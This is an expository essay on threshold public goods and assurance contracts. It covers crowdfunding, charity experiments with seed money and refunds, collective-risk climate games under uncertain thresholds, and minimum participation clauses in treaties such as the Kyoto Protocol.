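Comparing different projects at different distances from their goals is the weakest design, because it can't separate the pull of the target from the quality of the project. Following the same project over time is better, but a favourable newspaper article could raise both today's total and tomorrow's pledges. The effect of a deadline can also be mistaken for the pull of the target. Kickstarter backers are more likely to contribute in the first and last weeks of a campaign than in the middle, whether or not it succeeds, and many projects approach their targets in the last week.

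Comparing pledges in the hours just before and just after a project meets its goal avoids most of these problems. The product is no worse an hour later, and a pledge is safer than before, so a sudden drop in pledges counts against the third, fourth and fifth explanations. The comparison can't separate the first two. The drop could also come from another kind of selection, because the creator may stop asking for money once the goal is met, or her friends may have waited to make the pledges that complete it.

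An experimenter could pay random sums into some campaigns. This would show whether a higher total attracts more money, but backers who didn't know where the money came from could still take it as a sign of quality. Major news stories can create similar variation by distracting people from Kickstarter, so that projects launched on those days start more slowly for reasons unrelated to the projects themselves.

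An organiser could separate impact from quality by keeping the total the same and varying the target. Suppose some people see that $800 has come in towards a first stage costing $1,000, and others see the same $800 towards a complete project costing $2,000. Both groups have the same evidence that others like the project, but only the first is close to a goal. The two offers would have to be genuine, and the larger project might appeal to people for its own sake. Quality was not in question for the Purdue students, who knew exactly what each good was worth to them, so their response to a slow start must have come from what they expected the others to do.

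## What fundraising and pledge campaigns show

Real donors seldom know exactly what a project is worth to them, and most people who receive a fundraising letter throw it away. Economists have tested thresholds and refunds under these conditions by taking over parts of existing fundraising campaigns and randomly varying the offers sent to households.

### Seed money and refunds in one appeal

In late 1999 the University of Central Florida was raising money for a new centre for environmental policy. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, split part of the appeal into six small campaigns, each to buy one $3,000 computer. For each computer, they wrote to a different 500 households that earned more than $70,000 a year and had given to charity before.

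Depending on the letter, seed money, which an organiser secures before asking the public, covered 10, 33 or 67 per cent of the price. Half the letters promised a refund if the group fell short, and the other half explained that the centre would then spend the money on other running costs.

| Seed money | Still needed | Given without a refund offer | Given with a refund offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $2,700 | $202 (17 donors) | $379 (20 donors) |
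| $1,000 | $2,000 | $805 (33 donors) | $863 (31 donors) |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,485 (42 donors) | $1,775 (40 donors) |

Seed money made a much larger difference. The two groups with the most seed money gave 5.6 times as much as the two with the least. In the high-seed groups, 8.2 per cent of people gave, compared with 3.7 per cent in the low-seed groups, and the average gift was $39.87, compared with $15.42.

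James Andreoni predicted in 1998 that seed money would help because it can shrink the remaining gap until one donor could fill it alone, which removes the equilibrium in which nobody gives. But his theory implies that giving should jump from nothing to the full amount at some level of seed money, and in Florida it rose gradually. The groups with the least seed money gave $581, far less than the computers cost. Seed money should also matter little where a refund already makes it safe to give, yet its effect was about as large with a refund as without. List and Lucking-Reiley consider Lise Vesterlund's explanation more promising: donors who are unsure of a charity's quality take an early gift as evidence that it deserves support.

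The refund offer attracted no extra donors, as 91 people gave with it and 92 without it. Donors gave more on average with the offer, so the total was 21 per cent higher, at $3,017 compared with $2,492. The difference in the average gift is statistically significant only when the three comparisons are combined, and a single $250 cheque accounts for nearly half of the difference in the totals.

One reason for the small effect is that donors had little to lose without a refund. In most laboratory games, an unrefunded contribution is lost when the group misses its target, but in Florida it still went to the centre, which a donor who liked the centre might not have minded.

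A larger test in Australia found that a refund alone had no significant effect on how many people gave or how much. For *Impact of Rebates and Refunds on Contributions to Threshold Public Goods*, Donazzan, Erkal and Koh wrote to 24,000 households in 2009 on behalf of Life Goes On, a small charity that ran a telephone counselling service for people affected by serious illness. Each group of 2,000 households could pay for one $2,000 module of volunteer training, and half the groups started with $1,000 of seed money. Only 150 households gave.

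A refund combined with a proportional rebate did better, though only where there was no seed money. Twenty-one donors gave $1,850, while 11 donors gave about $327 where the charity offered neither. Donazzan and colleagues suggest that the refund and rebate together reassured people about a charity they had never heard of. But five gifts of $150 to $500 made up $1,550 of the $1,850, so the result depends on five households out of 4,000 and might not recur in a second mailing.

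None of the twelve groups reached its target. When the charity told its donors this, a couple of them offered the full threshold amount themselves. These failures were therefore not equilibria, since somebody was willing to fill the gap alone. These donors could not have known when they first gave that the others would give so little.

### Challenge gifts and matching gifts

A large donor can help an appeal with a challenge gift, which is a fixed sum given outright, or with a matching gift, which adds to other people's donations at a set rate up to some limit. *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity* (Rondeau and List, 2008) compared the two in an appeal by the British Columbia chapter of the Sierra Club of Canada, an environmental group. The club wanted to extend its school programme to another 200 children. It wrote to four groups of 750 supporters and promised everyone a refund if their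 group missed its fundraising target.

| Offer | Donors | Average gift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 target | 30 | $45.83 | $1,375 |
| $5,000 target, with $2,500 already given | 37 | $43.78 | $1,620 |
| $5,000 target, with the first $2,500 matched dollar for dollar | 36 | $34.31 | $1,235 |
| $2,500 target | 34 | $27.79 | $945 |

No group reached the target. The club had based it on past appeals, in which 13 or 14 per cent of supporters responded and the average gift was over $50. At those rates, 750 letters would bring in about $5,000. This time 4 to 5 per cent responded. An ordinary appeal that the club ran at the same time did even worse, so the experiment's design probably did not cause the shortfall.

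Rondeau and List conclude that challenge gifts raise contributions and matching gifts do not, but their evidence is weak. The challenge gift brought in seven more donors than the plain $5,000 appeal, a difference that chance could easily produce, and none of their tests could distinguish the effect of the challenge gift from that of the match.

The refund also made the two offers formally equivalent, because under either one the large donor's $2,500 went to the programme if supporters raised $2,500. The experiment therefore shows little about matching gifts without a threshold.

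The clearest result is that people gave less when the club set a lower target. The average gift was $27.79 with the lower target and $45.83 with the higher one, although the programme was the same and the lower target made it look like better value. Rondeau and List suspect that supporters took the cost as a sign of quality or responded to the need the club expressed.

They then ran a similar game with 240 students in groups of six. Each student had $12 and would receive $9 if the group reached its target. Students gave $7.53 on average with no leading gift, $6.84 with a challenge gift and $5.76 with a match. They already knew what the good was worth to them, so they could learn nothing about its quality from a leading gift. That fits the idea that seed money works in real appeals partly by giving donors information.

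### Green electricity

Some organisers sell a public good much like a private one, with a price, a description and a minimum number of buyers. *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good* opens with GreenChoice, a programme that the electricity company Niagara Mohawk introduced in New York State in 1995. Customers could add $6 a month to their bills. If they raised $864,000, or 12,000 customers paying for a year, the company would plant 50,000 trees and fund a renewable energy plant to serve 1,200 homes. Otherwise, it would refund the money.

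The company needed about 1 per cent of its 1.2 million customers to sign up. *The Private Provision of Public Goods* (Rose, Clark and colleagues, 1999) reports that the company then ran into financial trouble and cancelled most of the advertising. It mentioned the programme briefly in a bill insert and sent a brochure to about 3 per cent of customers. The sign-up rate from the insert and brochure stayed below 3.3 per cent.

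Rose and colleagues telephoned a random sample of households around Buffalo, described the programme, and invited people to enrol. They reached 179 households, of which 142 completed the interview and 29 signed up. The sign-up rate was 20 per cent among those who heard the whole offer, or 16 per cent of all households reached if everyone who declined the interview would have refused. None of the 142 remembered hearing of GreenChoice before.

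So at least 16 per cent of households were willing to pay when somebody explained the offer, many times the share the company needed. Ignorance of the programme seems to have been a greater obstacle than free riding. The figure is probably somewhat high as a forecast, because it is harder to turn down an interviewer than a leaflet, customers could cancel at any time, and the company suspended the programme before it collected any money.

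We don't know how many other customers would have gained from GreenChoice at $6 a month, because no one can observe what a windmill is worth to a household. Rose and colleagues studied this question by making a similar offer to a class of 100 students. Each could pay $3 towards a group investment, which would go ahead if at least 40 joined. It would then pay every student, including those who hadn't joined, a private sum between $0.50 and $5.50. Forty students would receive more than the $3 fee, 20 exactly $3, and 40 less.

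Forty-seven students joined, so the group succeeded. Rose and colleagues would have expected 50 if everyone had decided by comparing his payment with the fee. The total was close partly by luck, because mistakes in both directions roughly cancelled. Some students who would get only 50 cents joined, and some who would get $5.50 stayed out. Mistakes also roughly cancelled among the Cornell students who could pledge any amount.

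Rose and colleagues also asked the students how many others they thought had joined. None guessed 39, the number at which their own decision to join would have been decisive. Forty-seven joined anyway, and those who reported caring more about the group's earnings relative to their own were more likely to join.

Two smaller green power schemes reached their provision points. In Traverse City, Michigan, 200 customers agreed to pay an estimated extra $7.58 a month for a windmill, about 23 per cent of an average household bill. About 5 per cent of those who first signed up later backed out. In Fort Collins, Colorado, enough customers had agreed by early 1997 to pay about $10 a month for two turbines. Both towns were small enough for most people to hear about a well-defined local project, and neither scheme had a comparison group, so we can't say how much the threshold contributed to their success.

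### Birds in a hayfield

Bobolinks, a declining North American songbird, nest in hayfields when farmers want to cut the hay. A farmer who waits loses income, and the birds need about ten acres to themselves, so a project to protect them has a natural threshold. The Bobolink Project had raised money to protect them in Jamestown, Rhode Island, since 2007.

In 2014 researchers used the project for a small field trial of the refund bonus, described in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts*. They sent 2,000 letters to households in Jamestown and on nearby Aquidneck Island, asking for money to keep one field uncut for a year, which would cost about $5,000. All donors would get their money back if the appeal fell short. In three of the five groups, people who posted a cheque for at least $40 or $60 would also get a bonus of $20 or $40 on top of their refund.

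Bonuses cost the most when a campaign narrowly fails, and the researchers worked out that maximum before they started. If 124 people gave $40 each, the appeal would raise $4,960, just short of its target, and a $40 bonus for each donor would also total $4,960.

Sixty-six people gave a total of $4,377, an average of about $66. The researchers had expected 125 donors giving about $40 each. The post office returned about a quarter of the letters as undeliverable. If those letters had reached people who responded at the same rate, the appeal would have raised about $5,800. The out-of-date mailing list may therefore have mattered more than any of the terms offered to donors.

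The bonus had no significant effect on whether people gave. A $20 bonus was associated with larger gifts among people who had not supported the project before and smaller gifts among past donors. The researchers had predicted this pattern, but they do not claim to have established it with 66 donors across five groups. In their laboratory experiments, all five bonus schemes increased the total benefit to the group, but four left the organiser with a loss.

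### All-or-nothing or keep what you raise

Kickstarter's all-or-nothing rule is the plain assurance contract. Under the other main crowdfunding rule, a creator keeps whatever comes in.

Households in the Florida appeal were randomly assigned to much the same two rules. Donors offered 21 per cent more under the refund rule. But two of the three groups with a refund missed their targets, so the centre had to return $1,242 and kept only $1,775, compared with the full $2,492 from the groups without a refund. List and Lucking-Reiley advise fundraisers who expect a weak response to consider not offering a refund.

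That advice makes sense for a charity with other uses for the money. It suits a threshold good less well, because $805 is not enough to buy a $3,000 computer. If a creator keeps $805 and can't deliver the product she promised, both she and her backers are worse off than if she had returned the money.

According to Kickstarter's own statistics, a little over 40 per cent of projects have reached their target in recent years. The rate varies a great deal by category, and comics have succeeded about three times as often as technology projects under the same rule. So the overall rate depends heavily on who uses the site and what they want to make.

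The same problem affects comparisons between the two rules. Indiegogo, another large site, let creators choose between them, and Cumming, Leboeuf and Schwienbacher found that all-or-nothing campaigns there had larger targets and were much more likely to reach them. Creators who are confident of their projects, or have already lined up supporters, risk less by choosing all-or-nothing, so the rule may not explain the higher success rate.

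A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 strong projects each have a 60 per cent chance of reaching their targets and 100 weak ones each have a 20 per cent chance, whichever rule they use. If 80 of the strong projects and 30 of the weak ones choose all-or-nothing, about 49 per cent of all-or-nothing campaigns will succeed, compared with about 29 per cent of the others. This gap of 20 percentage points comes entirely from which projects chose each rule.

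Creators also choose their targets. An all-or-nothing creator has a reason to ask for the least she can manage with, since a higher target raises the risk that she gets nothing. A creator who keeps whatever she raises can set an ambitious target without that risk, so missing it is less informative. Researchers can adjust for the size of the target and the type of project, but not for what a creator privately knows about her chances. A site could settle the question by assigning the rule at random, though creators might not accept this.

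### Pledges to move house

People can also pledge to act if enough others make the same pledge. In 2001 Jason Sorens, then a graduate student in political science, proposed that 20,000 libertarians move to one thinly populated American state, where they would be numerous enough to influence its politics. Signers of his Free State Project promised to move within five years of the 20,000th signature, which made the pledge an assurance contract with a threshold of 20,000 signatures. In 2003 the signers voted for New Hampshire as the destination.

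The project reached 20,000 signatures in February 2016, about fifteen years after it began. About 2,000 people had already moved without waiting for that total. The five years allowed for moving ended in early 2021, and by 2022 the project counted a little over 6,000 movers. Even if all of them had signed the pledge, only about 30 per cent of signers had kept it, compared with roughly 95 per cent of the customers who signed up for the windmill in Traverse City.

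The Traverse City pledge cost a few dollars a month, while the Free State pledge meant a new home and often a new job. Traverse City could also collect through customers' bills. The Free State signers had put down no deposit, and many had signed years earlier, when they were younger or had fewer ties.

The low rate also undermines the condition, because the signers wanted 20,000 neighbours and the threshold counted signatures. If three signers in ten move, it takes about 67,000 signatures to produce 20,000 movers. A signer who in 2016 expected so few to move could reasonably have stayed at home, feeling that the others had not met their side of the bargain.

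## When no one knows where the threshold lies

The Free State Project needed 20,000 signatures because Jason Sorens chose that number. Other thresholds occur in nature, and no one knows beforehand exactly where they lie. A fish stock collapses if it falls below some critical size, and a disease becomes resistant once people have used enough of an antibiotic. The same uncertainty applies to the warming that would destroy the polar ice sheets, and to any point at which AI systems become too dangerous to develop further. At best, people know a range in which the threshold lies, and their reasons to act depend on how wide that range is.

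### A dike against an unknown flood

Suppose the ten neighbours need a dike, and each will lose $100 if the river floods. If they know that an $800 dike will hold, they can settle on $80 each as before, since each would lose $100 if their contributions fell even a dollar short.

Now suppose that nobody knows how high the river will rise. The dike they need might cost anything from $780 to $820, with every amount equally likely, and money spent on one that proves too low is lost. Within that range, each extra dollar raises the chance that the dike holds by 1/40, which is worth $2.50 to someone who stands to lose $100. If the other nine pay $82 each, he will pay $82 too, and the dike is certain to hold.

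If the threshold lies somewhere between $700 and $900, each extra dollar in that range raises the chance that the dike holds by only half a percentage point, which is worth 50 cents to the neighbour who pays it. Below $700 the dike is sure to fail, so an extra dollar there does nothing. Each neighbour therefore does best by paying nothing, whatever the others do. Yet as a group they should spend the full $900, since paying $90 each is better than losing $100 each.

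In general, let X be what each person loses if the group misses the threshold, and let the threshold be equally likely to lie anywhere between Qmin and Qmax. If a unit of contribution costs c, paying enough to be safe can be an equilibrium only if

X ≥ c × (Qmax − Qmin).

If the range of possible thresholds is no wider than $100, the neighbours have the same coordination problem as with a known threshold. If it is wider, they are in a prisoners' dilemma, where self-interest leads them to an outcome they all like less than cooperating.

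Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. If each neighbour might lose anything from $50 to $150, but still $100 on average, the calculation doesn't change for anyone who judges by averages. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, reached the same two conclusions about treaties. He added that even when the threshold is known, treaties usually fail to prevent a catastrophe if avoiding it is worth only a little more than it costs.

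An assurance contract with a target of $900, the top of the range, could in principle solve the neighbours' problem, because each would again be pivotal if they all pledged $90. But if the pledges came to $899, the organiser would have to return money that could have built a dike with a 99.5 per cent chance of holding. If the neighbours expect him to build it anyway, their pledges are no longer pivotal and the problem returns.

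### The collective-risk game

The best-known experiment on shared danger, reported in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), keeps the threshold fixed and varies the risk to a group that misses it. Players in groups of six received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account, which needed €120 by the end. If the group reached that target, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they lost their savings with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

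| Chance of losing savings if the target is missed | Average kept if nobody pays | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The middle columns explain much of the result. At 10 per cent, players were better off taking the risk, so missing the target did not show a failure to cooperate. At 50 per cent, taking the risk and reaching the target paid the same on average. Only the 90 per cent version tests whether people can cooperate when it benefits them. Half of those groups failed, most of them narrowly, although success would have left each member about €16 better off than doing nothing.

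The players could not tell one another what they intended to give. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, suspected that groups would do much better at a known threshold if they could talk and if preventing the damage cost little compared with the damage itself, but that neither would help much if the threshold was unknown.

### An unknown threshold and an unknown loss

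They tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15 from a separate fund. Before buying, the students made non-binding proposals for the group total and non-binding pledges of their own.

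In the basic version, the group needed 150 chips. In another, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and in the last, both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel set the uncertain figures after the students had contributed.

| What was uncertain | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
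|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others but bought about half as much. In 16 of their 20 groups the loss was certain, and in the other four its probability was at least 80 per cent. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Both failures in the basic version happened because one person bought far fewer chips than promised.

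The payoffs explain the difference. When the threshold lay between 100 and 200, a group could be sure of safety only if everyone bought all 20 chips. Each member would then have been €14 better off than if no one had bought any. But a student who skipped the ten expensive chips saved €10 and gave up only €2 in expectation, because doing so reduced the student's chip payments by 50 cents and raised the chance of a €15 loss by 10 percentage points.

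About 30 per cent of these students bought nothing, as selfish players would. Slightly more bought exactly ten chips, presumably the cheap ones. Each cheap chip cost its buyer a net 5 cents and brought the group 50 cents, so many people were willing to help when it cost them very little.

### Finding the dividing line

A range of 100 chips is very wide. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) uses the same game with narrower ranges, all centred on 150. An expensive chip cost €1 but returned 5 cents to its buyer, for a net cost of 95 cents, so the condition for cooperation allows a range of up to 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips.

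| Chips needed | Value to a student of buying one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the model predicted. At 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't certain to escape still had at least a 30 per cent chance. The breakdown supports the model more strongly than a general finding that uncertainty is harmful would, because the model predicted a specific range width at which cooperation would fail, and the change occurred between the ranges on either side of it. The results for the top and bottom rows match those of 2012, so the later paper seems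 to reuse those sessions and add 30 new groups.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

These students paid once and could not react to what others had done. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play Milinski's ten-round game. Players started with $40 each, made pledges before the first and sixth rounds, and lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if the group missed the threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. For the rest it could be anything from $0 to $240, and some of these groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

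| Threshold | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Uncertainty made groups less safe, but contributions did not collapse. In the model, selfish players facing the widest range would pay about $11 between them, but these groups paid $101, close to the $107 that would have been best for the group. Complete safety would have cost all six players everything they had, so even a perfectly cooperative group would have accepted a 56 per cent chance of the loss. The fall from 90 to 42 per cent therefore mostly reflects the higher cost of safety. In Barrett and Dannenberg's one-shot game, by contrast, groups passed up protection that was well worth the money.

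Unlike the wide warning, the narrow one significantly increased payments in the second half of the game. The chance of success rose from 42 to 61 per cent, but with only ten groups in each version, the rise could be luck. Groups that received the narrow warning could have guaranteed their safety for $132, or $22 per player, but only two of the ten paid that much. The average group paid $124, almost exactly what the model predicts if each player acts in their own interest.

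People may also learn from a warning that the danger is closer than they thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, 750 people played online in groups of five, with 40 tokens per person. Some groups first expected a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They contributed more after the warning, but only 28 per cent of groups given the wider new range and 36 per cent of those given the narrower one reached 150. Of the groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start, 28 per cent reached 150.

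The experiment also produced two exceptions to the usual pattern. Groups facing a range of 50 to 150 contributed no less than groups who knew that the threshold was 100. And only 64 per cent of groups reached a known threshold of 150, while all groups reached a known threshold of 100. At 150, each player had to contribute 30 tokens to keep 10, when doing nothing would have left them 4. At 100, each contributed 20 to keep 20. The smaller gain at 150 leaves less room for disagreement about who contributes, and the result fits Barrett's conclusion that a known threshold helps much less when safety is barely worth the contributions it requires.

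### Players with unequal means

Countries differ in wealth and in how much they have already polluted. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the threshold was certain, but a computer created inequality among the six players. For the first three rounds, it made three players (the "poor") pay the maximum and the other three (the "rich") pay nothing. When players then chose for themselves, the groups tended to keep to that pattern, with the rich paying much less than the poor. When players could announce what they intended to pay, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor trusted them, and far more groups reached the threshold.

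Without such an arrangement, poorer players often carry more than their share, as both *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* report from versions of the collective-risk game. Uncertainty about the threshold reduces cooperation among unequal players too. It probably makes a fair split harder to agree on, because nobody knows the total.

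### How far students can speak for states

Barrett and Dannenberg compare their game to the climate using an estimate that the large ice sheets could tip at a carbon dioxide concentration between 350 and 550 parts per million. If the model fits, countries might agree that 350 is the safest limit, pledge too little to meet it, do less than they pledged, and end up above 550. But whether a range of 200 parts per million is too wide for countries to cooperate depends on what each would lose and what each cut would cost. The experimenters set those losses and costs for the students, but no one has reliable figures for states. Hurlstone and colleagues urge caution about their own results for the same reason.

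The students also knew more than governments do. They knew the range and that every value in it was equally likely, and they could contribute enough to exceed the top of it. A government doesn't know the top of the range, and the world may already have crossed the threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports mixed findings on whether groups do worse when they don't know the odds. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024), an article in *Nature Climate Change*, argues that such deep uncertainty makes tipping points poor triggers for action. It also warns against confusing policy targets, such as 2°C, with properties of the climate. Negotiators can set a precise target while the danger remains uncertain, and missing the target by a little need not cause a catastrophe.

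Governments also differ from students in ways that could make them better or worse at coordinating. They negotiate for years and can respond to one another, which may help, since players cooperated more in the repeated game than in the one-shot version. But there are nearly 200 governments, and Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, found in a theoretical model that small groups facing high risk are more likely to coordinate. The students also spent money that an experimenter had just given them and learned the outcome within the session, whereas ministers spend taxpayers' money to prevent damage that may come after they have left office.

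The experiments are more useful for testing the reasoning than for forecasting what countries will do. They show that when the range of possible thresholds is wide enough, people may not act on a shared fear of disaster, even if they can talk and would all gain from cooperating. They don't show whether the range for a real danger is that wide. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that states should not rely on the threat of disaster to make them cooperate. They point instead to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, whose members restricted trade with countries outside it.

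## Treaties that take effect at a threshold, and the states that hold out

A government first signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, and later ratifies it to give its formal consent to be bound. Most treaties among many countries bind no one until enough governments have ratified, at which point the treaty enters into force. Economists call this rule a minimum participation clause. According to an experimental study, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), almost all international environmental treaties have one.

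A treaty that takes effect only after enough states ratify it is an assurance contract between them. A country that ratifies early owes nothing until then, so it need not cut its pollution or give up a weapon while its rivals carry on. This has the same effect as a refund, but no one holds a deposit that could make a country comply once the treaty is in force.

Negotiators can set the threshold as a number of states, as a share of the problem, or as a list of names.

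| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Date of entry | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Seas Treaty (2023) | 60 states ratify | January 2026 | In force, with 86 parties by March |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 states ratify, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | February 2005 | In force, but its last emission targets ended in 2020 |
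| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 states with 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions ratify | November 2016 | In force, though the United States has left |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states ratify | None | Nine of the 44 are missing |

If a treaty takes effect once a set number of states ratify it, any state can substitute for any other. A threshold based on share of emissions gives large polluters more weight, which makes sense for a climate treaty because ratification by 55 small island states would do little for the climate. If the treaty names the states that must ratify, none of them can be replaced.

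### Ten countries and one treaty

Suppose that ten countries can each choose whether to cut their pollution. A country that cuts pays 1, and its cut is worth 0.3 to every country, itself included. A country that cut alone would lose 0.7, so none does. Yet each cut is worth 3 to the group, and if all ten countries made one, each would gain 3 − 1 = 2.

Now suppose some of the countries sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the members as a group. With three members, each cut costs 1 and brings the group only 0.9, so none of them cuts. With four, each cut brings the group 1.2, so they all cut. The table shows what each country gets from a treaty with four or more members.

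| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together get | Each remaining member gets if one leaves and the others go on cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 14 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 18 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 20 | 1.7 |

Without a minimum participation clause, only four countries join. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would stop cutting and its own gain would fall from 0.2 to zero. No outsider wants to join, because it would gain 0.5 as a fifth member instead of 1.2. The ten countries together gain 8, out of a possible 20.

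No third party can enforce a treaty between states, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. He also studied a version in which countries interact repeatedly and can punish one another, but only with punishments they would not later prefer to call off. In both versions, treaties achieved little when many countries shared the resource. With the figures above, 100 countries would still produce a treaty with four members, which would capture 116 of a possible 2,900.

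The number of members depends on the costs. In a version of Barrett's model published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, ten countries choose how much to cut, and each further cut costs more than the last. Three countries join and achieve about 12 per cent of what full cooperation would add. The model doesn't determine which three, since every country would rather stay outside. The strangers who needed six pledges out of ten had the same difficulty settling who would pledge.

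Finus (2004) points out in *Modesty pays* that models of this kind help to explain why countries find cooperation hard, but not why some treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol, have so many members. He lists the minimum participation clause among the changes economists have made to these models to account for such treaties.

### A threat that the others may not carry out

If the treaty takes effect only when all ten countries ratify, a country that refuses gets nothing instead of 2.0, because its refusal also stops everyone else's cuts. Each country is pivotal, as under the unanimity clause that Schmidtz proposed for public goods, and does best by ratifying.

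But if one country refuses anyway, the other nine must decide whether to abandon the treaty as they said they would. If they abandon it, they get nothing. If they drop the clause and go ahead, each gets 1.7 and the refuser gets 2.7, 0.7 more than if it had ratified. A government that expects the nine to act in their own interest will therefore not believe the threat, and has no reason to ratify.

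But one of the nine may then leave for the same reason, and the refuser comes out ahead only if at least seven others keep cutting. If the treaty shrinks to four members, the refuser gets 1.2 and would have done better to ratify.

We can find where the shrinking stops by working up from four. Members of a treaty of five, six or seven get at most 1.1, so each would rather leave, even knowing that the treaty would shrink to four, because an outsider then gets 1.2. Members of a treaty of eight get 1.4, so none of them would leave if that meant the treaty shrinking to four. Countries that think this far ahead could therefore keep a treaty of eight together without making threats they would regret carrying out. Game theorists call such a treaty farsightedly stable. A treaty of ten isn't, because the first country to refuse can expect one more to follow and the other eight to stay, which gives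 it 2.4.

This is a lot of foresight to expect from governments. The simpler lesson from the table is that the members' threat to give up is weak when they could do well without the refuser and strong when they need that particular country, as four members do in this example and countries do when they try to ban nuclear tests.

### Why states choose fewer than all

Countries also write the minimum-participation clause themselves, and *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models why they would choose a level below full participation. In the model, countries first set the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose how much to do. Only some of them sign, and the minimum keeps the treaty in place. Carraro and colleagues say in the earlier working paper that this explains why all countries often agree to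 such a rule even though some do not intend to sign.

In the ten-country example, a country that plans to stay out gets 1.2 if four countries join and 2.4 if eight do, so it might want a high minimum. But it prefers a requirement of nine, which gives it 2.7, to a requirement of ten, under which it must contribute and gets only 2.0. If nobody knew which country would stay out, each would expect 1.8 from a requirement of nine and would prefer ten. Countries are more likely to settle for less than full participation when some already expect to stay out.

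Governments that want to ratify may also be unable to, because they lose an election or a vote in parliament. Suppose each of the ten countries independently has a 70 per cent chance of being able to ratify, and that exactly the required number ratify whenever enough of them can.

| Ratifications required | Chance that enough countries can ratify | Average gain to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 7.9 |
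| 5 | 95% | 9.5 |
| 6 | 85% | 10.2 |
| 7 | 65% | 9.1 |
| 8 | 38% | 6.1 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.6 |

The best requirement is six. A higher one would bring more cuts if the countries met it, but they would meet it too seldom.

Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) examined the best ratification level for a treaty on the greenhouse effect. They found that it changes little with circumstances, and that a larger number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects. The second finding seems to contradict Barrett, but in the example a larger group makes the share of willing countries easier to predict. A requirement of 60 out of 100 countries would be within reach about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for six out of ten. The calculation does not account for the weaker incentive to ratify in a large group, where each country is less likely to be pivotal.

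### What Russia gained from the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. It could take effect only once those that had ratified it accounted for at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States produced 36.1 per cent and Russia 17.4 per cent, so either could stay out as long as the other joined. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would not ratify. Without Russia, the remaining countries accounted for only 46.5 per cent, so the protocol could no longer take effect unless Russia ratified it.

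Russia already had generous terms. The protocol allowed it to emit as much as it had in 1990, although its emissions had fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed, and it could sell the unused part of its allowance to other countries. In November 2001, negotiators in Marrakesh nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from about 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year.

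In May 2004 the European Union, which badly wanted the protocol to take effect, settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin said the trade agreement would help the protocol's chances in Russia. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after countries agreed on the text.

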